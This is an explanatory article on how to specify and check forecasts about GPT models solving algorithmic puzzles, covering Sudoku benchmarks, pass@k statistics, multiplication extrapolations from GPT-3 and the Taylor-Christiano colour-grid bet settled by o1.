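# Forecasting when GPT models will solve algorithmic puzzles, and what counts as solving them

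## What a forecast about a model and a puzzle has to specify

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they answer a question by writing a continuation of it. The best-known family is OpenAI's GPT series, whose main releases are numbered (GPT-3, GPT-4, GPT-5). Since about 2021, people forecasting these systems' progress have often picked a small puzzle and predicted which numbered model would solve it. Such a prediction has to specify many details, though it seems easier to settle than one about "intelligence" or "reasoning" because a puzzle has a right answer that anyone can check.

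Most puzzles in such forecasts are algorithmic, meaning that the rules are exact, a known step-by-step procedure finds the answer, and a program can check it. In Sudoku, a familiar example, the solver starts from a 9 by 9 grid with some digits in place and has to fill in the rest so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains all the digits from 1 to 9. Computers have long solved such grids by search, as Sakana AI (2025), a Japanese research company, noted when it released a Sudoku test for language models. A forecast about Sudoku is therefore about what a language model can do, and the forecaster has to specify under what conditions.

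The forecast "GPT-5 will be able to solve Sudoku" can be checked against *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which reports GPT-5's results on 21 kinds of puzzle at several levels of difficulty, with the same prompt and settings throughout. One of the 21 is Sudoku, which is called Solo in Simon Tatham's collection of computer puzzles. GPT-5 solved five of five trivial grids, none of five easy ones, five of five normal ones and four of five hard ones. These results don't settle the forecast, because the hard grids support it and the easy ones count against it.

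The zero on the easy grids is odd, though five grids is a small sample. GPT-5 averaged about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the easy grids, compared with about 1,270 on the trivial grids and 18,000 on the hard ones. So something other than difficulty probably caused the failures, perhaps a misreading of the format. The forecast has no rule for such failures either.

An instance is one concrete puzzle, such as a particular Sudoku grid, and instances of the same puzzle can differ enormously, most obviously in size. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a test that generates its own problems, describes models that get 80 to 90% of 4 by 4 Sudokus right but fewer than 10% of 9 by 9 ones. Publication also matters, because a model may have seen a published grid and its answer in its training text. Testers keep held-out instances unpublished for this reason. Generating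 new instances serves much the same purpose. *BeyondBench* varies the number of empty cells between 30 and 50, permutes digits and shuffles positions, which gives more than 10^20 possible grids.

### Prompt, tools and scaffold

The prompt is the text the model receives, which consists of the puzzle and any instructions. Two published Sudoku prompts differ widely in their instructions. The one in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) tells the model to use only the techniques of human solvers, forbids backtracking (trying a digit, following the consequences and undoing it if they lead to a contradiction), and asks for only the 81 digits of the solution. With that prompt, GPT-4o completed none of 1,000 grids and had a cell accuracy of 44.62%. OpenAI's o3-mini completed none of 10.

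*DIVE* (2026) contains a prompt of the opposite kind for GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5. The prompt tells the model to backtrack and explains how: record which digits each row, column and box already contains, compute the candidates for every empty cell, and treat a cell without candidates as a contradiction. This is a general method that can be given with any Sudoku, since it includes no solution to a particular grid. One could defensibly call it either fair help or doing the model's work for it, so a forecast has to specify beforehand which view applies.

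The demand for "the 81 digits and nothing else" also affects the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. GPT-4o does its working in the answer itself, so the demand prevents it from doing any. Reasoning models such as o3-mini are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, and they can still do so out of the user's sight. o3-mini spent an average of 265.7 seconds on each grid before it failed. Both models scored zero in that experiment, but probably for different reasons.

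A forecast has to specify a model's reasoning setting as well as its name, because users can often choose how much a model reasons. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. With one unaided attempt at each puzzle, GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of them with reasoning switched off and 27.0% at the highest setting, or 81 times as many.

Tool use means letting the model call outside programs while it works. Waugh's second test gave the models three tools, for making a move, checking the board for broken rules and starting over. On the 84 puzzles common to both tests, GPT-5.2's score at its highest setting rose from 20.2% to 56.0%. A code interpreter changes the task more, because a model can use it to write and run a Sudoku solver, and the forecast is then about programming. Tools may still account for only part of a model's accuracy. Srivastava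 and colleagues report that GPT-5's overall accuracy across all their tasks fell by 16.81% when it had no tools.

The scaffold, or harness, is the program that feeds a model its prompts, keeps its notes, runs its code or selects among its answers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists what a description of a scaffold should cover: the model, prompts, tools, memory, verifier, policy for recovering from errors, and the boundary at which a human steps in. Elicitation is the effort testers put into prompts, scaffolds or further training to get the best performance from a model. Waugh deliberately did almost none and calls his results baselines, so the 56.0% should not be taken as the highest score anyone could get from GPT-5.2.

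### The items to fix

The forecast about GPT-5 and Sudoku leaves at least nine things unspecified. The right-hand column below shows one way to specify each of them. Other choices would make a different but equally good forecast.

| Item | What the vague forecast leaves open | One way to close it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Which version of GPT-5, at which reasoning setting | The largest GPT-5 model on public sale, at its highest setting |
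| Instances | Size, difficulty, published or not | 100 new 9 by 9 grids with 50 empty cells and one solution each, from a named generator |
| Prompt | Who writes it, and whether it may teach a method | One text for all grids, under 1,000 characters, with the rules but no method |
| Tools | Code, a rule checker, web search | None |
| Attempts | How many tries, and who picks the best | One per grid |
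| Budget | Tokens, time, money | At most 50,000 tokens per grid |
| Success rate | Once, usually, or always | At least 90 of the 100 grids |
| Judge | Who decides, and what happens to broken runs | A checking program that a named person runs; a timeout counts as a failure |
| Deadline | When the question closes | Six months after the model goes on sale |

Forecasters tend to discover these items one at a time, while arguing. In the forum discussion *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, held before GPT-4 existed, one participant asked how anyone would know they had found the right prompt. Another proposed asking the model a physics question 1,000 times, having human judges count the correct answers, and paying out if more than 95% were correct. A third wanted to count the first answer that looked like a solution, after discarding at most three obviously nonsensical ones. The most complete proposal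 was that GPT-4 would win 99% of 1,000 games against a Go program that plays random moves, given a suitable input of less than 1,000 bytes. This specifies the opponent, the number of games and the success rate, and the byte limit restricts how much Go instruction the prompt can contain.

The same discussion shows that even the model is hard to define in advance. One participant defined GPT-4 as a model that OpenAI would release before the end of 2022, with "GPT" in its name and at least ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, too late to meet that definition, and did not publish its parameter count, so nobody outside the company can check whether it meets the size requirement.

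The definition of a solution can change which model ranks higher. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) scored models in two formats. One required a complete solution in a single response, and the other was a game of several turns that ended at the first wrong digit. On fifteen 4 by 4 puzzles, o3-mini solved 73.3% in the first format and 60.0% in the second, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60.0% in the first and 73.3% in the second. The gap is two puzzles, with one run per puzzle, so it may well be noise. Still, on these results, a forecast that o3-mini would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at Sudoku would have been right in the first format and wrong in the second.

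A forecast also needs a rule for counting broken runs. In Waugh's tests with tools, timeouts and similar infrastructure errors affected 27.8% of GPT-5.2's runs on one set of puzzles and 39.6% on another. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, counts every such error as a failure, which is strict but leaves nothing to negotiate afterwards. The budget for money and time can be just as contentious. An attempt with tools cost $9.74 for GPT-5.2 at its highest setting and $41.52 for the more expensive GPT-5.2-pro, and the longest attempt by any model in Waugh's study took 14.3 hours. Two people may disagree about whether a model can solve a puzzle, yet both accurately report what they saw, because one waited 14 hours and the other stopped after two minutes.

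### What a failure proves

The prompt causes the most argument of all these items. Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented with GPT-3 at length in 2020, explained that if some prompt gets correct answers out of a model, the model has the ability, but wrong answers may be due to the model, the wording, too few examples or the settings. One working prompt is therefore enough to prove the claim "there is a prompt that works", while refuting it would mean trying every prompt, which nobody can do.

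Other GPT-3 users came to the same view. A blog post, *GPT-3*, argues that a failed task proves only that the prompt didn't work, and illustrates the model's sensitivity to wording with four slightly different prompts for the opening of a story, each run five times. A comment in the discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* adds that the temperature setting can mislead testers. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next token, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely one. If that leads to a wrong answer, the model will repeat it every time, even if sampling at a higher temperature and ranking the results would nearly always produce the right one. Repeating a question at temperature zero is therefore effectively a single attempt, even though the consistent failures may look like stronger evidence.

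The asymmetry between success and failure has limits. A success can mislead if the model guessed, had memorized the grid, or was given a prompt that gave the answer away. Failures are evidence, though not proof, that no prompt works. If many motivated people have searched for a working prompt and found none, most likely none exists. A public prize, such as the $10,000 one for the A::B rewriting puzzle, motivates this kind of search.

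A more interesting objection comes from a blogger who had once accepted the argument. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* holds that ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022, "proved Gwern wrong". According to the post, GPT-3 could already do most of what ChatGPT did, but only for people who knew how to word a request. For everyone else, an ability that the default model does not display is effectively missing.

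This does not affect Branwen's argument about what a failed test proves, but it does show that "some prompt makes it work" and "it works when an ordinary user asks" are different forecasts. The first can come true long before the second. Someone worried about what a determined person could do with a model needs the first forecast, while someone planning to rely on the model in an office needs the second.

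They also need different tests. For the first, the natural rule is an open search with a deadline. If nobody has demonstrated a working prompt by then, the answer is no, though everyone accepts that it might be wrong. For the second, one could collect prompts from fifty people who have not seen each other's wording and average the success rates. This largely removes the asymmetry, because a failed prompt counts against the model as much as a successful one counts in its favour.

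### One success in ten, or ten out of ten

Even with the prompt fixed, a model may solve an instance on one try and fail on the next. Write p for the single-attempt success rate, the chance that it solves the instance in one try. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one success, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

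The chance that all k attempts succeed, the all-k reliability, is

all-k reliability = p^k.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this second measure under the name pass^k, on the grounds that such work calls for consistency. The two diverge fast. With ten attempts:

| Single-attempt rate p | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 65% | one in ten billion |
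| 0.9 | practically 100% | about 35% |

A forecast about whether a model can solve a grid has to specify how success is measured. A model that solves it only one time in ten will probably produce a success that somebody can post online, but even a model that succeeds nine times out of ten will probably fail a test that requires ten correct solutions in a row.

For algorithmic puzzles, pass@k has a practical meaning that it lacks elsewhere. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, describes it as the score of the best of k samples, picked by an oracle. In Sudoku, a short program can be the oracle, since checking a full grid takes only the rules. A scaffold that draws ten answers and submits whichever passes the check turns a model with p = 0.1 into a system that is right about 65% of the time on its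 one official attempt. A rule of "one attempt" must therefore specify whether it means one answer from the model or from the whole system.

Both formulas apply only to independent attempts at one instance. Attempts aren't independent if the model can see its earlier tries, or if one attempt changes something that a later one depends on. The formulas also fail for averages over many instances. Suppose a model always solves half of the grids in a set and never solves the rest. With its average rate of 0.5, the formulas give a pass@10 of 99.9% and an all-ten reliability of 0.1%, but the true figure for both is 50%.

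Real results lie between the extremes. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, an agent built on GPT-4o averaged a single-attempt success rate of 22.22% on the hardest level. Cubing that rate gives 1.1% for three successes in a row, but the measured figure was 8.89% because the successes clustered on certain tasks. The correct method is to calculate the measure for each instance and then average the results.

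Nobody knows p exactly, so testers have to estimate these quantities from a record of n attempts with c successes. Chen and colleagues point out that simply putting c/n in place of p gives a biased estimate. If p is 0.5, for example, the true pass@2 is 0.75. Two attempts give no success a quarter of the time, one success half of the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The corresponding estimates of pass@2 are 0, 0.75 and 1. Weighted by how often they occur, they average 0.625, which is below the true value.

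Their replacement asks a counting question: if one drew k of the n recorded attempts at random, how often would the draw contain at least one success? With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, the answer is

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose a model solves a grid in 2 of 10 attempts and the forecast concerns pass@3. Of the C(10, 3) = 120 ways to pick three attempts, C(8, 3) = 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Treating 20% as the model's true success rate would instead give 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. For a set of puzzles, the estimates are averaged. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem and considered k up to 100. They report in their abstract that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

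"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports that the best temperature depends on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. For one of the paper's smaller models, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. A tester who tunes the settings for one value of k may understate the model's success rate at another.

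All-k reliability has a matching estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is useful only when the number of attempts, n, is much larger than k. *AgentWorld* (2026) works the example of 8 successes in 10 trials, gets 2.2% for eight successes in a row, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the true rate were 0.8, however, that chance would be 0.8^8, about 17%. The estimator is right on average, but with ten trials and k = 8 it can only return 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so the result of a forecast based on it would depend largely on luck.

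*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a record with no successes does not establish a true success rate of zero. A model that solves a grid 26% of the time will still fail ten attempts in a row about one time in twenty. The paper also notes that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, and neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training. This makes it hard to forecast when a capability will arrive, because the forecast usually concerns a model that does not exist yet, and the only available success rates are those of its predecessors.

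## Multiplication and the early predictions about GPT-4

Participants in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* had only GPT-3's scores on which to base their forecasts of GPT-4. One of them would have been surprised if GPT-4 could multiply 5- or 6-digit whole numbers with more than 90% accuracy, but expected it to be pretty good at addition. The multiplication forecast specifies the size of the numbers and a success rate, but not the prompt, the tools or whether the model may write out its working.

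### The extrapolation to 400 trillion parameters

One commenter replied that the answer depended on the number of parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion, and the commenter said it could already multiply 2-digit numbers about half the time, so a model 10 to 100 times larger might manage 5 or 6 digits. The estimate of half was too high. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, reports 29.2% accuracy on 2,000 random problems with solved examples in the prompt, 27.4% with one example, and 19.8% with none.

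Another comment used better numbers and concluded that 5-digit multiplication would take about 400 trillion parameters. The comment is very short, but the reasoning seems to go like this:

1. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got about 10% of 2-digit products right, and the full model got about 30%. A model roughly ten times larger is therefore three times as accurate.
2. One more step of that kind takes 2-digit products from 30% to nearly 100%.
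3. On subtraction, GPT-3 loses nine-tenths of its accuracy between 2 digits and 5. If multiplication behaves the same way, 100% on 2-digit products means 10% on 5-digit ones.
4. Two further steps take that 10% to 30% and then to 90%.

That makes three steps. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion is a factor of about 13.5, so the result is 175 billion × 13.5³, or about 430 trillion. Steps of exactly tenfold would have given 175 trillion.

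The subtraction figures match the copy of OpenAI's results in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), where GPT-3 scored 98.9% with 2-digit numbers and 9.9% with 5-digit ones. The 10% for the smaller model is less certain, because the main text of OpenAI's paper says only that it was below 10%, and the estimated parameter count is very sensitive to this score. By the subtraction analogy, GPT-3's 29.2% on 2-digit products corresponds to about 2.9% on 5-digit ones. Three threefold gains raise that to 79%, a little short of the target. If the smaller model had scored 5%, each step would have multiplied accuracy by almost six, and two steps would have been enough, giving an estimate of about 32 trillion parameters.

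The analogy with subtraction is a worse problem. OpenAI tested no products of numbers longer than 2 digits, so the commenter borrowed the drop from subtraction, where the work grows in proportion to the number of digits. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so it takes 4 one-digit products for 2-digit numbers and 25 for 5-digit numbers. A crude estimate assumes that a model gets each one-digit product right with a fixed probability q and makes no other mistakes. Then 29.2% accuracy on 2-digit numbers means q⁴ = 0.292, so q is about 0.735. The chance of a correct answer on 5-digit numbers is 0.735^25, or about 0.05%, rather than 2.9%. Reaching 90% on 5-digit numbers would require a q of about 0.996.

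When someone in the thread asked whether GPT-4 could do their taxes, the reply was that GPT-4 would not multiply accurately enough but that three more scalings should do it. The reply included an offer to bet $1 on this extrapolation at even odds. The bet was that GPT-7 would do the multiplications in a tax return, in whole numbers, with 90% accuracy. At that accuracy, a return with several such multiplications would often contain an error, so even a win would not have meant usable tax returns.

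The calculation left out two points raised in the thread. The first was that a change to the model's design, perhaps to the way it reads numbers, might improve multiplication drastically. The second was that correct multiplications are easy to generate as training data.

### The predictions of August 2022

About seven months before GPT-4 came out, a second forum thread, *What’s the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won’t be Able to Do*, collected predictions of tasks that seem easy but that GPT-4 would still fail. Several of the tasks were algorithmic. After the release, some participants tested the predictions on GPT-4 or on Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that reportedly ran a variant of it.

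| Task | Prediction | What people tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 5-digit numbers | Fails, even with a chain of thought | 12345 × 13579 | Wrong with ordinary working, right with a three-part prompt |
| Reversing a string of text | 65% that it fails | A few English sentences | Mostly right; the predictor conceded |
| Parity, without a chain of thought | Fails on some instances | No reported test | Open |
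| Counting a word in a sentence | Over 60% that it is unreliable, except perhaps for single-digit counts | A sentence with five occurrences | Right, but the prediction had exempted such small counts |

The multiplication forecast was right that the middle digits would be wrong. Asked to work out 12345 × 13579 step by step, GPT-4 answered 167461605. The correct product is 167632755, so GPT-4 got the first three digits and the last one right but the five in between wrong. At least three of the five partial products in its working were also wrong.

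Someone then got the correct product from GPT-4 by using three prompts. In the first, they told it to multiply the second number by each digit of the first and output nothing else. In the second, they told it to check those results, correct any errors and append the right number of zeros to each. In the third, they had it add the results one at a time, each in its own sentence. Since the forecast had allowed a chain of thought, this result counts against the forecast, unless one thinks that the person who wrote the prompts did the planning for the model. But it was a single success, on two numbers that each follow an obvious pattern. A success rate on random 5-digit numbers would have been more informative.

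String reversal had looked like a safe choice for a task GPT-4 would fail. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 reversed fewer than 1 in 200 single words, and the predictor had seen a later version of GPT-3 fail three times on an 80-character sentence. Just before GPT-4's release, the predictor repeated that GPT-4 probably wouldn't be able to reverse 100-character strings consistently, but said success at 50 characters wouldn't be surprising. GPT-4 correctly reversed a 76-character sentence, while Bing Chat made two small mistakes on the same sentence in one test and none in another. After some more tries, the predictor judged the prediction wrong. That judgment was generous to GPT-4, because a handful of sentences, at least some of them under 100 characters, can't show that it reverses 100-character strings consistently.

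The parity problem asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. Changing any one digit flips the answer, so a model that looks at only most of the string can do no better than guessing, which is right half the time. The prediction was that GPT-4 would not generalize to *any* instance without writing out its working. No finite number of right answers could refute this, since one wrong answer on a long string would confirm it. That makes it a very safe forecast, and it would have been more useful with a stated length and success rate. Banning written working is still a good condition because it isolates what the model can compute before it writes anything.

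The word-counting test used a rhyme containing "all" five times. One participant reported that GPT-4 counted correctly without being told to go step by step. The forecast had made an exception for single-digit counts, so this result didn't test it. Another participant asked how reliable Bing Chat was with bigger numbers, but got no answer.

People could also make mistakes when checking answers. A participant described a game with four pebbles on a 2 by 2 grid, in which players take turns removing one pebble or two adjacent ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 claimed that the first player can force a win. Someone later posted a new answer and commented that GPT-4 "solves it fine now", but the new answer reached the same wrong conclusion. The second player can always win by taking the diagonally opposite pebble if the first player takes one, or both remaining pebbles if the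 first player takes two. People may accept a fluent explanation even when a program could quickly check the answer.

### What later tests measured

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested GPT-4 and the model behind ChatGPT between January and May 2023 on multiplying numbers of up to 5 digits. GPT-4 got 59% of the 3-digit by 3-digit problems right and ChatGPT got 55%, but accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. The participant who would have been surprised by 90% accuracy on 5- or 6-digit numbers was right about GPT-4 under these conditions.

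The extrapolation doesn't look bad here either. It implied that a model one step beyond GPT-3 would get roughly 10% of 5-digit products right, which isn't far from the actual result of nearly zero. But GPT-4's size is unpublished, so it isn't clear that GPT-4 was one step beyond GPT-3.

The crude model of independent slips does worse. If GPT-4 gets 59% of problems right when each requires nine one-digit products, it should get about 23% right when each requires 25. Its accuracy actually fell further, so slips in the one-digit products can't be the only errors. Mistakes in carrying are an obvious possible cause. *Close enough?* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on products from 2 by 2 up to 3 by 4 digits and found that accuracy generally declined as the problems involved more carrying.

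Dziri and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that small errors compound, so the chance of a fully correct answer tends to zero as the number of steps grows. The conclusion depends on errors going uncorrected. A model that checks its work and repairs mistakes can do better, which is the main reason not to treat the 2023 results as a permanent limit.

Their analysis also explains why models fail on the middle digits, which, unlike the first and last, can't be predicted without most of the calculation. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. Because 5 × 9 ends in 5, for example, 12345 × 13579 must also end in 5. The first digit is nearly as easy to guess, because the first digits of the factors supply about 79% of the information needed to determine it. Models still don't always get both right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily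 and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) reports that two small Llama 2 models from Meta confidently and correctly gave 2 as the first digit of 592 × 392, although they most likely had no general method for such products. Yet they often failed on the last digit of a product, which takes only one single-digit multiplication. Since a correct first digit may be just a good guess, a forecast should count only fully correct answers.

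By 2026, models could multiply much longer numbers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through 8-digit multiplication, that smaller models collapsed at 4 digits, and that every model failed at 15. The models were presumably working without a calculator, since a calculator can easily handle 15 digits. These results rule out any claim that language models are stuck at 3 digits, but they don't settle whether current models meet the forum's original threshold, because accuracy above 50% at 8 digits doesn't imply accuracy above 90% at 5 or 6.

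The number of digits is only a rough measure of difficulty. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found a better one, the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits, which strongly predicts accuracy. By that measure, 12345 × 13579 scores 10 × 10 = 100, while 10000 × 13000 scores 10 × 3 = 30, although both are 5-digit multiplications. A forecast about "5-digit products" should therefore specify that the digits are random.

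### Why parameter count was the wrong variable

Larger GPT-3 models were clearly better at arithmetic, so it was reasonable to look at size, but the extrapolation varied only the number of parameters. Later models also differed from GPT-3 in how they split numbers, how much they wrote before answering and what they trained on. Even within GPT-3, simple arithmetic took more scale than skilled translation, and *gpt-4 prediction*, a post by the blogger nostalgebraist, cites this as an example of how unpredictable the order of new abilities is.

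Before a language model reads text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. A participant in the earlier forum discussion counted the number tokens in GPT-2, whose tokenizer GPT-3 reused. There were 819 single tokens for numbers up to 1,000, but only 88 more up to 10,000 and 5 more up to 200,000. Most 3-digit numbers therefore reach the model as a single symbol that doesn't show their digits. Nearly all 5-digit numbers are split into several tokens, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, says it is unpredictable where large numbers will be split. Long multiplication, however, requires lining up digits by place value. The participant suggested that a model might need just ten number tokens, one per digit.

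OpenAI's word puzzles suggest that tokens do matter. GPT-3 could reverse almost no words, but it recovered about two-thirds of words with a random space or punctuation mark inserted between each letter and the next. The separators probably helped by breaking the word into letters before the model read it. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) reports that GPT-2, a far smaller model than GPT-3, became highly accurate at addition and subtraction after further training on problems with every number split into its digits, even on 4- and 5-digit tasks where GPT-3 did poorly. This is evidence against the idea that only more parameters would help, though the paper concludes that multiplication demands more.

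Awkward tokens make arithmetic harder to learn, but other results limit how much of the difficulty tokens can explain. Dziri and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on 90 million multiplications of up to 4 by 4 digits, with one token per digit, and it still failed on 3 by 3 problems. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B scored 100% on simple addition and subtraction, even though its vocabulary includes multi-digit tokens such as "147". The model has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters and had no special training in arithmetic.

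Written working probably matters more for multiplication. People do long multiplication from right to left and find the leading digit last, because the carries move that way. A model that has to answer at once must produce the leading digit first, which requires accounting for every carry. If it writes out its working, it can compute one partial product at a time and read back the earlier results. GPT-4's success with the three-part prompt shows how much a prompt can improve a model's multiplication without adding parameters.

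In 2023, writing out the steps helped GPT-4 only up to a point. When Dziri and colleagues put fully worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy improved at most problem sizes but still fell to zero on the largest. Later reasoning models write much longer chains of thought and can go back and check a step without being told to. This probably explains much of the progress to 8 digits, though their training data also changed.

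Models do better on numbers that appear often in text, according to *Language Model Behavior*, which is another reason to distrust a test on 12345. Training data could also help more broadly by teaching the procedure, and the forum remark about easily generated examples was half right about this. Dziri's team trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications of up to 4 by 2 digits. The model became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on worked solutions had the same result. So did continuing to train long after the model had mastered its training problems, which cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for worked solutions.

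So a developer could apparently buy a high score at a given size. Covering every problem up to 5 by 5 digits would have taken about 9.1 billion examples, which the team estimated would cost $12 million with plain answers and $700 million with worked solutions. A smaller sample might well have been enough, and a lab that wanted 5-digit multiplication did not need 400 trillion parameters. Forecasting multiplication therefore partly means forecasting whether the developer will choose to train for it. Some of the 2022 predictions dealt with this by excluding models trained specifically on the task.

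Multiplication is almost trivial for a system that can use a calculator, and the forecasters knew this. The person who predicted that GPT-4 would fail at 5-digit multiplication added that the prediction would obviously be wrong if "GPT-4" included a system that could run its own Python programs. The person who made the string-reversal prediction made the same exception. Another participant was less careful and was 90% sure that GPT-4 would not be able to give today's date, but it could because OpenAI had put the date in the prompt.

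## Coloured-stone grids: Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano's forecasts for 2024

A forecaster who names one exact task risks someone finding a prompt that works, as happened with 12345 × 13579. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who publishes a yearly collection of AI predictions, allowed for this in 2023. She wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if a model solved a certain prompt, but that something similar and easy for humans would probably stay unsolved. She set July 2025 as the date for checking the forecast.

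The prompt, which a commenter elsewhere credited to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, asks for a sequence of 20 words. It must contain exactly two cases of a word appearing twice in a row and exactly two of a word appearing three times in a row. Most people would read this as two doubles and two triples, which use up 10 words, plus 10 other words that differ from their neighbours. Read literally, the task is impossible, because a triple such as "tree tree tree" contains two overlapping doubles. Two triples therefore contain four doubles, and the prompt allows only two.

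Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, tried the prompt on GPT-4. It gave a valid sequence of letters instead of words, then a sequence of only 18 words, and got it right once he asked for 20. When he tried again with a clearer wording, GPT-4 padded the sequence with placeholders such as "unique8". Repeatedly saying that he was unsatisfied didn't help, but the model corrected its answer as soon as he explained that "unique8" isn't a word. Christiano concluded that GPT-4 nearly had the ability. With more training, or an instruction to persist, he expected the model to keep thinking until its answer no longer changed on reflection.

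### Held-out problems and unaided answers

Taylor also posted a harder puzzle, a 3 by 3 grid whose four corners had to differ, and kept another offline. Christiano welcomed the held-out problem but wanted a handful, say three. He added that it would be cool to have five to ten and plot the success rate as ChatGPT improved. Taylor wrote six more, bringing the total to seven. When another participant posted a better prompt, she tried it on three held-out problems, and ChatGPT solved one. She called this significant progress and thought the question was now partly whether developers would build better prompting into their models.

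Holding problems back matters especially in a public bet, because people discussing the bet publish the puzzle, often with attempted answers. Holding problems back also stops people from tuning a prompt to the one puzzle everybody can see.

The two also had to agree on what counts as the model's own answer. Christiano ran Taylor's puzzle with a general instruction to answer first and then refine. The model's output was a grid with the corners A, A, A and B, along with a statement that all four were distinct. Christiano pointed out that they weren't, and the model then fixed the grid. He was willing to count this as a failure, and Taylor agreed that a model should have to succeed without anyone pointing out its mistakes. That is the right rule, because finding the mistake was the step the model had failed at.

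Christiano then made up a puzzle that GPT-4 couldn't do. In a 4 by 4 grid, one row and one column must each contain a single letter four times, a second column must contain some letter three times, and all other rows and columns must have four different letters. Most of the solution follows from the rules. The uniform row and column cross, so they share a letter, say A. Every other row already contains that A and can't have another, so the column with three equal letters needs a new letter, B, in its other three cells. The last two columns can then use C, D and E in different orders:

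```
A A A A
A B C D
A B D E
A B E C
```

### What each of them predicted

| Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2024 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | An agent built on a language model can fill his 4 by 4 grid | 70% |
| Christiano | Taylor, with an hour or so of tinkering, can't design a task like these that is easy for humans but hard for the best public agent | About 50%, which he called a wild guess |
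| Taylor | The best language model solves fewer than 4 of 8 puzzles, namely one already under discussion and her seven held-out ones | "Probably" |

Christiano defined "easy for humans" as a task that at least 5% of college graduates can do within five minutes. This generous definition counts a task as easy even if 19 out of 20 graduates fail it, which gave Taylor more tasks to choose from and made Christiano's own forecast less likely to come true.

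Christiano was willing to replace his 4 by 4 grid with held-out puzzles of similar complexity, so his 70% forecast came close to directly contradicting Taylor's. A 70% chance on each of eight puzzles means 5.6 solved on average, but a model that solves one is more likely to solve the others, so the actual number could easily have been much higher or lower.

Neither forecaster thought that much depended on the result. Christiano said he would update if his 70% forecast failed, without saying by how much. Taylor said that if a model solved the puzzles, she might multiply her estimate of the speed of short-term progress by 1.6. She wouldn't be hugely surprised, because she had picked the puzzles as some of the easiest things that models still failed at. Progress in language models also hadn't much changed her long-term expectations about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full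 range of human intellectual abilities), which she thought would need many other technologies as well.

Christiano therefore asked Taylor what she was confident language models wouldn't do soon. Her example was finishing the video game *Ocarina of Time* after less than 100 hours of play in Zelda games, without walkthroughs or hints designed for the game. She thought a model probably wouldn't do this by 2033. Christiano expected it before 2033 and guessed a 25% chance within two years if developers made a serious effort, but he doubted anyone would bother. The game would have been a better test of their disagreement than the grids, but a bet on it might have taken nine years to settle.

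### The result

In December 2024 OpenAI released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model. Taylor gave it eight puzzles about arranging red, green, blue, yellow, white and black stones, and it solved seven. It also solved the 20-word prompt. Taylor wrote that Christiano had expected this result and she hadn't, and she told readers to credit the two of them accordingly. Christiano's account of what GPT-4 lacked was also good, since reasoning models are trained to do much of what he described, working on an answer and checking it before they give it.

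Anyone can check the grids by hand. Taylor's opening puzzle was a 3 by 3 grid with exactly one row and exactly one column of a single colour, different colours within every other row and column, and four different corners. This was o1's answer, with K for black:

```
R K G
K K K
W K Y
```

The middle row and column are black, the other rows and columns have three colours each, and the corners are red, green, white and yellow. The black row and column have to be in the middle, because a single-colour line along an edge would give two corners the same colour. There are six choices for the middle colour and 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 for the corners, which makes 720 solutions out of about 10 million ways to fill the grid. A random guess would be right about once in 14,000 tries.

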